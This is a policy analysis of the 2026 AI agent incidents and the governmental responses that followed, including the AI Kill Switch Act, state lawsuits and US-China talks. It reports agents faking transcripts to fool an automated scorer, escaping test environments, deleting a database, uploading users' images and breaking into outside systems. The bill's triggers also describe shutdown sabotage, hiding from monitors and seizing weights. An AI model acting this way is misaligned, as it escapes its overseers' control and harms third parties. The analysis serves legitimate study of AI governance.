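Even the transcripts were not entirely reliable, because the agents had developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, though the examples they saw were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records. But if agents can alter the records a provider relies on, attribution will be harder than the 2023 argument assumed.

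The public might also have heard nothing if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a LessWrong post, argues that it was fortunate the agents attacked another company, because this exposed the failures inside OpenAI. Some evidence supports this view. An OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while" internally (quoted in CNAS, 2026). In May, agents had already used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face, apparently without public alarm. Platformer also noted that no rule required OpenAI to publish the details it eventually released.

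### Other incidents of 2026

Problems with AI agents extended beyond the Hugging Face break-in and beyond OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. A machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) adds that Anthropic's agents, as well as OpenAI's, reached the systems of outside companies during security tests.

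In some incidents, a provider has nothing to interrupt, as when an agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS. OpenAI counted 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database collects incidents involving agents, which may help people see patterns that no single company can see.

In other cases, the intended victim's own defenses stop the attack. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos told the same Senate hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker toward the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had taken the basic precaution of changing its default passwords. Unlike the agents at Hugging Face, this system was helping a human attacker.

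The Australian case caused little known damage but quickly got a national leader's attention. In September, the government announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal that held "non-sensitive" data from the public healthcare system. OpenAI said its models had been looking for answers to questions about Australia during an internal test and had taken actions the company did not intend. *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* (Siew, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed an agency's general inbox.

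Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long, and said there would be "legal consequences". The same week, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's agents had also interfered with US government websites. OpenAI denied that those incidents were security breaches but called the behavior "unexpected and concerning".

The agents at Hugging Face had taken far more than the agent in Australia. But the Australian breach affected a government directly, and OpenAI's delay gave the prime minister a specific reason to be angry.

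## When have past disasters made governments act?

Disasters usually get governments' attention but change the law much less often, and the number of deaths explains little of why some change it and others don't. Governments acted fastest where people had already worked out a response and an institution was ready to adopt it. The agent incidents of 2026 had fairly clear causes, but no international body was ready to respond and the leading powers did not agree on what to do.

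### Windows that open and close

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account of how events lead to new policy. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, it explains how governments make decisions about problems that people can think about in more than one way. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run separately most of the time. In the problem stream, officials come to see something as a problem they should solve, often because of a major event. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that the strongest proposals are thorough and easy to put into practice. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. When the streams meet, they open a policy window, a short period in which large changes can pass.

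A disaster can create the problem and change the public mood, but it can't supply a finished proposal. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone has time to consider the options from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. Most opportunities for new policy pass before anyone uses them. The 2023 comment went straight from a frightened public to treaties. On Kingdon's account, someone would need to have a treaty in mind before the public became frightened, and be in a position to promote it.

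Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, criticizes the framework because its concepts are flexible enough to fit almost any case. Whether a law passes or fails, one can explain the result by saying that the streams did or didn't meet. Kingdon's account is therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting what a government will do.

### How often a disaster changes policy

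Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studies focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that draw attention to a problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often responded by trying to broaden the issue or contain it. A company whose AI agents had caused a disaster would have an obvious reason to contain the issue, for instance by blaming one badly designed test.

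Getting an issue debated is much easier than passing a law. In the United States, only about 3% of the bills introduced in a given Congress become law, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*. Laws passed after disasters often pay for the damage but do little to prevent the next disaster. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* reports that from 1988 to mid-1996, the main federal program for reducing future damage spent less than 2% as much as general disaster relief did. A later study estimated that each dollar spent on reducing future damage yields four dollars in benefits. Birkland argues that prevention gets less money because politicians gain more from immediate and generous relief.

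After a disaster, governments sometimes change things that had worked. Following the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved FEMA, the federal disaster agency, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had been reasonably good, and that the attacks gave no reason for this change. He thinks the new emphasis on terrorism left the country less able to deal with natural disasters.

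Single cases like these can't show how often disasters lead to better policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the disasters that 85 countries suffered between 2007 and 2011 with each country's later progress in reducing disaster risk. Countries that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual did not improve more than the others, and may have improved slightly less. For example, policy hardly changed in either Australia, where deaths from floods and storms were almost three times the long-term average, or Canada, where they were less than half of it.

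The governments in this study graded their own progress, which makes the data less reliable. A new kind of accident might also surprise people more than floods and storms, which are familiar. Still, if disasters had a strong and regular effect on policy, some sign of it should have appeared in data from 85 countries.

Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020 and found that three of them (23%) had helped to change the country's basic approach to floods. The number of deaths made little difference. A flood in 1910 killed 27 people and led only to minor adjustments, while one in 1987 killed eight and led to a new law. Heavy attention from the press or parliament wasn't necessary for a change in approach.

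Cost did seem to matter, because the three floods that changed policy were also the three most expensive. If cost were irrelevant, the probability of that would be only 1 in 286, because there are 286 ways to choose three floods from 13. However, historians may look harder for the effects of expensive floods, and the flood of 2005 reinforced an approach that the government had begun to adopt by 2001. It also mattered whether people were already pressing for reform. Before the flood of 1868, for example, the Swiss Forestry Association had been warning that cutting down forests made floods worse.

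Governments were slow even in the successful cases. The main laws came nine years after the flood of 1868 and four years after the flood of 1987. At that pace, rules on AI would come long after open models had caught up.

### Three nuclear accidents

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The instruments indicated it was closed, so the operators did not realize the reactor was losing cooling water, and part of the core melted. The two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

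The nearly harmless accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 changed American regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists changes including better operator training, regular emergency drills, a duty to report significant events immediately, and at least two resident inspectors for each plant. The industry also founded its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

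Earlier American nuclear accidents had killed people but attracted much less attention than Three Mile Island. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the difference partly to timing and distrust. Less than two weeks before the accident, Hollywood had released *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up. A spokesman for Three Mile Island then said there was no risk of a meltdown, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon contradicted him. Support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60% to 45%.

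It is less clear that the new rules made plants safer. The NRC says they did, but it is describing its own work. The forum post cites internal NRC reports that inspectors still missed whole plants or didn't know enough to see what needed changing. It gives INPO more credit because the industry's own engineers understood the reactors. Sources also disagree about how much the accident slowed construction. CNAS (2025), a think tank, cites an analysis that associates the accident with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, but the post attributes most of the American slowdown to economic trends and rules that predated it.

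Three Mile Island did not lead to a treaty, because the radiation stayed in the United States and American regulators could fix the failures the accident exposed. Other countries improved their training and control rooms. According to NucNet's *Three Mile Island led to sweeping and permanent changes*, the accident also sped up a plan by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to offer voluntary safety reviews, which began in 1982.

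The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986, led to two treaties. The Soviet government kept quiet about the explosion until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the IAEA's board asked for the treaties on May 21 and told the drafters to hurry. Governments adopted both on September 26, five months after the explosion. One obliges a country to warn others about an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and the other covers emergency assistance. The treaty on warnings took effect a month later, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

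The drafters could work this fast because much of the thinking was already done. The IAEA had published *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), and the board told the drafters to take them into account. Both documents came out of a June 1982 meeting of experts, and the IAEA had circulated model assistance agreements as early as 1967. The Soviet Union was also already an IAEA member, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new organization during the Cold War.

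However, the two conventions cover what governments do after an accident and don't require anyone to build a safer reactor. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to warn other countries about an escaped agent. The 2023 commenter expected a ban on training larger models, which would be far more demanding because it would stop countries from building something they want.

The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but internationally it produced only a non-binding action plan. Two likely reasons are that the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap, warnings and assistance, and that most of the damage was in Japan. Some countries did reverse their nuclear policies, which suggests that much depended on domestic conditions. In an earlier example from the forum post, public support for nuclear power was similar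 in France and Germany, but Germany's anti-nuclear movement found an ally in the Green Party and largely stopped new construction, while the French movement had no such ally and failed.

### The ozone hole and COVID-19

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Industry fought regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. The world has since phased out about 98% of the substances the protocol covers.

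By 1985 the United Nations Environment Programme had built a forum for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont developed profitable substitutes for CFCs and dropped its opposition, and George Shultz, the US secretary of state, supported a strong treaty even though the administration generally disliked regulation. The ozone hole made the problem urgent, but without this preparation it might have led only to more years of argument.

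The ozone case is encouraging because governments acted on a measurement, before any visible disaster. It is a less promising precedent for limits on AI training, because DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell the same customers a substitute. An AI company that has to stop building more capable models has no obvious substitute to sell.

COVID-19 did far more harm than any of these events, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that it caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths. The paper lists several fairly simple precautions that governments have mostly neglected since, including stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and improving air filtration in buildings. Governments did strengthen the International Health Regulations in 2024 and, after more than three years of negotiation, adopt a pandemic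 agreement in 2025. But the agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not taking part.

SARS, a disease related to COVID-19, killed fewer than 1,000 people in 2003 and led to a major revision of the same health regulations within two years. COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people but led to a slower response. This may be partly because the pandemic kept governments busy for years and because the United States and China quarreled over where the virus came from.

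### Scoring the incidents of 2026

These cases suggest five conditions that make an international agreement more likely. The scores below are rough judgments.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Ozone hole | COVID-19 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
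| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Political alignment | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Available solution | Mainly national | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Binding agreement | None | In 5 months | None | In 2 years | In 5 years, weak | Too early to say |

The United States and Britain have government bodies that can test AI models and investigate incidents. But no international body does for AI what the IAEA did for nuclear power in 1986, when it had technical experts, experience in drafting agreements and both superpowers as members.

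OpenAI confirmed within days that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own, but the break-in did not disturb most people's lives. The public did feel the effects of a cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, but *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved.

An agent from OpenAI, an American company, also crossed a border when it got into an Australian government portal. But it reached only non-sensitive data, which is far less serious than radioactive fallout on Swedish farms, so Australia had little reason to demand a treaty, though it had good reason to complain to OpenAI.

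Political alignment gets the lowest score, because the United States and China are competing to build the strongest AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot would not change this by itself. In a simplified version, a country compares leading the race with following. Leading is worth V and following is worth S. An AI disaster would cost every country D, whoever built the AI. If p is the chance that the country's own AI is safe and r is the chance that its rival's is, then

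gain from leading = V − S + (p − r) × D.

If the country thinks both AIs are equally safe, p − r is zero and D doesn't affect the gain from leading. Even if a frightening incident convinces its leaders that a disaster would be much worse than they had thought, they gain just as much from leading as before. If they trust their own engineers more than their rival's, the incident makes them want to go faster. If V − S is 10 and p − r is 0.1, for example, the gain from leading rises from 20 to 30 when D rises from 100 to 200.

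This argument assumes that each country decides alone and that somebody will build the AI anyway. A treaty that stopped both countries would avoid D altogether, so a larger D should make them more willing to sign one. The paper accepts that a severe enough warning shot could work if it led governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for harm. The model is therefore a good reason to doubt that fear alone would slow the race, but it does not rule out fear helping to produce an agreement.

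The last condition, an available solution, was partly in place. People had proposed better monitoring, independent evaluations and a halt to more capable models, but the first two are much closer to being ready than the third. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds a sixth condition, that the event has to turn people against further AI development. A cyberattack can have the opposite effect, because companies and governments may respond by buying more AI to defend themselves.

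The 2026 incidents resemble Three Mile Island more than Chernobyl. They did little physical harm, exposed a company's poor judgment and gave the public reasons to distrust what it said. After Three Mile Island, that combination produced national rules and an industry safety body, but no treaty.

### How much can five cases show?

Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but there are only five past cases. Chernobyl and the ozone hole have all five conditions, so we can't tell from them which ones were necessary. Perhaps a trusted institution and a finished draft are enough, and the other three make little difference.

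People also chose these cases because they are famous, and an accident often becomes famous because governments reacted to it. A fair sample would include accidents that people have forgotten, as well as agreements that governments reached without a disaster, such as the Antarctic Treaty. The scores have a similar problem, because anyone who knows that the Montreal Protocol succeeded can easily conclude that the politics of 1987 were favorable.

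It is hard to say what a disaster caused, even in a single case. *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan* questions matching each disaster with one legal change, since disasters often speed up changes already under way. People had been trying to regulate CFCs for about a decade before scientists reported the ozone hole. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* acknowledges that one accident is weak evidence for its lessons.

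The studies of Swiss floods and of 85 countries avoid some of these problems, though they concern natural hazards. Like the famous cases, both suggest that death tolls poorly predict what governments will do. The Swiss study also supports the idea that it matters whether some people already want reform. These two conclusions are more reliable than the full list of five.

### Leaders with something to lose

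Some people who want governments to restrain AI think all these comparisons are misleading. Floods and reactor accidents rarely threatened the politicians in charge, who could wait until the public demanded action. An AI that escaped human control could kill the politicians too. If they understood this, they would treat it as seriously as a possible war and not need a disaster to persuade them. On this view, nuclear weapons are the better comparison, because governments recognized their importance before anyone had exploded one.

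*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that comparisons with nuclear technology are common and influential in debates about AI. Governments did take nuclear weapons seriously in advance, but responded by trying to build them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but could not agree on the details. They set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war. *How will the world respond to “AI x-risk warning shots”*, a forum question, asks whether events like Hiroshima lead governments to build up deterrent forces by default. Something similar happened after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik.

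AI differs from nuclear weapons in one way that helps the argument. A government that built nuclear weapons expected to control them, so it could believe that having more made it safer. A government that expected its own AI to turn on it would not have that reason to race. If both rivals expected this, they would share an interest in stopping, which the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to the same degree in 1945.

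The argument therefore depends on whether leaders come to believe in the danger without seeing it. The response to the ozone hole shows that scientific evidence is sometimes enough, and the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 before any disaster. But scientists could measure the ozone damage as it grew, and the order against Fable 5 concerned cyberattacks, which officials already understood. An AI takeover is harder to demonstrate in advance. Critics of the argument also point out that people, probably including politicians, often change their minds because of something they have felt or seen.

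## What did governments do after the 2026 incidents?

By early December 2026, the incidents had led to investigations, a Senate hearing, several bills, a lawsuit and advice from federal agencies. The United States and China had also agreed to talk about AI incidents. No government had responded with a binding limit on training AI models. The US government's most forceful step of the year, ordering Anthropic to withdraw two models, came a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it cannot have been a response to it.

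### What was already under way

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026, more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked. He had planned to sign a similar order on May 21 but pulled back because he feared it would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking.

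The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing. The order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers.

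The administration's 60-day schedule for the framework, set before the break-in, ran from June 2 to August 1. It reportedly finished the framework in early August, so the timing is no evidence that it was reacting to the break-in. Officials might have changed the framework's content after July 21, when OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, but outsiders cannot check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. In early November, the administration declined to produce the key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

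The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". By July 8 the government had used export controls against Anthropic, asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to selected partners, and then cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. These actions came before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials on July 10. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objects that the current government does so in secret and without a statute. It points out that an administration could give one party's national committee access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's committee.

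Whether voluntary or not, the framework would have done little about the July break-in, because its early-access period comes before a release and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two of the leading Chinese open models.

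### Investigations, lawsuits and advice

On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he sent Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by October 1. Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not done more once its staff knew about the agents' behavior, and complained that it had redacted important details from its report. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI told both senators that it had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

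Besides the break-in, the senators were concerned about warnings from AI researchers. That week Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the two companies of putting beating their competitors ahead of safety. Hawley's letter also cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. It is hard to tell how much of the inquiry came from the break-in, by then two months old, and how much from these warnings.

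In 2023, a LessWrong reader predicted that any politician who proposed banning something like ChaosGPT before a disaster would be mocked on late-night television. Three years later, a Republican chairman cited odds of human extinction in an official letter. Something had worked as a fire alarm in the limited sense that it had become acceptable in Congress to sound worried.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Altman declined to attend, and the senators spent much of the hearing on liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," Hawley said, as Liu reports. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that state laws on negligence and defective products may already cover some of the harm. Criminal law fits less well because it often requires proof that a person intended the act. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage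 to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was not careless. No one has reported that the Hugging Face break-in caused any of those harms, so a law limited to them would probably not have applied.

The states went a little further. In September, California subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models. Unlike Hawley's invitation to Altman, the subpoena has legal force, but it only requires the company to hand over information. Rob Bonta, the attorney general who served it, also joined more than 20 other attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models urgently. Mawson reports that they were responding to cyber incidents at AI companies, which makes their request one of the responses most clearly linked to the summer's events.

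On September 29, a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in California under the state's law against unauthorized computer access. LASST is not asking for money. It wants an injunction that would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If LASST won, a court order would require OpenAI to prevent such break-ins, but it would not restrict which models the company could train.

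Claims Journal reported in November that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had filed a second suit, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, to block further work on the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the technology. They want a remedy close to the one the 2023 commenter expected, but from a state court instead of a treaty.

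In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NSA published ten practices for dealing with rogue AI agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). OpenAI did worst at detection and reporting in July, so the advice covers the right problems. But it is voluntary, so it does not resolve the concern Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised at the hearing that companies may never disclose many of these incidents.

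### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill most closely associated with the break-in. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, calls the break-in the trigger for the bill.

That is only partly right. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before anyone outside the two companies learned whose agents they were. The sponsors must already have been working on the text, as John Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. This also helps explain why the bill fits the July incident badly.

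Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

- It runs an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- It offers that system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

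A covered company would have to remain able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

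The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use these powers after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
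- It hides an ability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting or getting hold of its own weights. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. It could pay up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

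#### Would it have applied in July?

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill probably would not have covered the break-in, or at least not clearly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so it fails two of the bill's three conditions for coverage. The government could have argued that a real company's servers are not part of a test, and that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, not the unreleased research model. OpenAI would still have had grounds to dispute coverage while the agents kept running.

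Even if the bill had applied, it would not have shortened the longest part of the delay. OpenAI could already stop its models in July, but it did not understand what its agents were doing. Requiring a working off switch would not have changed that, and the reporting deadline would have come too late to help. If OpenAI had recognized the problem on July 8, when the agents got back onto the internet, its report would have been due on July 23, ten days after Hugging Face locked them out.

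The bill would fit better if it covered a company's internal models and treated a test as over once an agent reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part.

#### Downloaded models

The bill hardly touches open-weight models. A developer that only publishes weights does not provide a hosted service, so it would seem to fall outside the definition. A company that earns enough by running an open model for customers could be covered, but it could switch off only its own copies. CISA would have to review the definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available, so it might try to widen them later, but that would not enable a developer to stop copies that other people have already downloaded.

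Lieu seems to have been thinking mainly of rented models. In August he argued for passing the bill within the year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already breaking into other companies, according to Ted Lieu's office (2026). Those models are a reasonable place to begin, since a government can order someone to stop them. But the 2023 commenter was most afraid of agents on downloaded models, and the bill doesn't address that fear.

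#### Who would hold the switch

Supporters of the kill switch bill say current law leaves a gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI noted that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Critics on both the left and the right worry more about government control of the switch. For Stan, the catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The conservative site Townhall warned in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) that officials could shut down AI "on a whim".

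"On a whim" is an exaggeration. The secretary would first have to find that an incident had occurred, the order would have to be proportionate, and Congress would receive a report. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The critics still have a good point about the triggers, because agents routinely pursue goals that nobody intended. Read literally, the fourth kind of incident could include a shopping agent that orders the wrong thing, so an official who wanted a pretext would usually find one soon. The company would also have to obey while it appealed to the secretary, and the appeal would fail automatically if the secretary did not answer within five days.

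But Lieu and Moran's bill should be compared with what the government already does. In June, before any incident had occurred, the government made Anthropic cut off two models by using export rules that Congress had written for other purposes. The bill would not have allowed an order on those grounds. The danger is that it would leave the old power in place, so an administration would have both. Congress could address much of the objection by narrowing the fourth trigger and stating that the new procedure is the only way to order a shutdown.

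In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

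### Other bills, and the argument about China

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, focuses more on routine oversight than on emergencies. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and it covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast traces it to a draft they published in June, so this idea also predates the break-in. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new duties in these areas. Trahan proposed in November to let states keep stricter laws, but she had not yet published new text. Lieu opposes any federal standard that would prevent states from going further. This dispute could easily delay both bills, although nearly everyone involved says they want more safety rules.

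Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do what the 2023 commenter expected governments to do. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Sanders argued that company leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology. By November, Reason reported, Casar was calling a narrower ban his priority for the next Congress, one on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

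Bills like this one raise the question of what China would do. At the September hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared that worry. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked why China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

Gallego's question is good but doesn't settle the matter. The Chinese government has obvious reasons to want agents under control, but it could try to control them while still building stronger ones, much as the American government is doing. His point is better evidence that China would accept rules about stopping and reporting rogue agents than that it would accept limits on training. The United States could also easily test Ernst's claim by offering to pause if China did.

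### Washington and Beijing

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and on September 25 and 26 the two sides announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents.

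ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks between the two countries a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version has "AI Dialogue". The two names probably mean the same thing, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has ordered his government to write "super intelligence" instead. The American name could be misread as an agreement to discuss machines far more capable than people.

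The same confusion affects reports of the next summit, in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, and Trump said they had talked about superintelligence but not how to define it. Given how he uses the word, he may only have meant AI. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Xi and President Biden had already applied the same principle to nuclear weapons in 2024, when they agreed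 that people should control any decision to use them.

The incident channel is the most relevant result for the fire alarm argument. After Chernobyl, governments adopted a treaty that obliged them to warn each other about accidents. China and the US agreed on their channel faster, nine weeks after OpenAI's admission, but it is much weaker because it lets them pass on warnings without any published duty to do so. The agreement may also have had causes other than the break-in. The statements quoted in the press do not mention a specific incident, and Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, describes the channel as part of a package that included military crisis communications and tariff cuts.

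A channel could still be useful. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could prevent escalation. Officials who have dealt with each other over small incidents would also find it easier to negotiate after a large one.

Australia's prime minister promised "legal consequences" after an OpenAI agent got into a government statistics portal. This is the clearest case of an incident prompting a national leader to threaten action, though the threat has not yet produced a rule. The European Union's AI Act is binding law and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents. But the EU adopted it in 2024, so it was not a response to the 2026 incidents. Britain's testing of models through AISI also predates them.

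### The companies and the public

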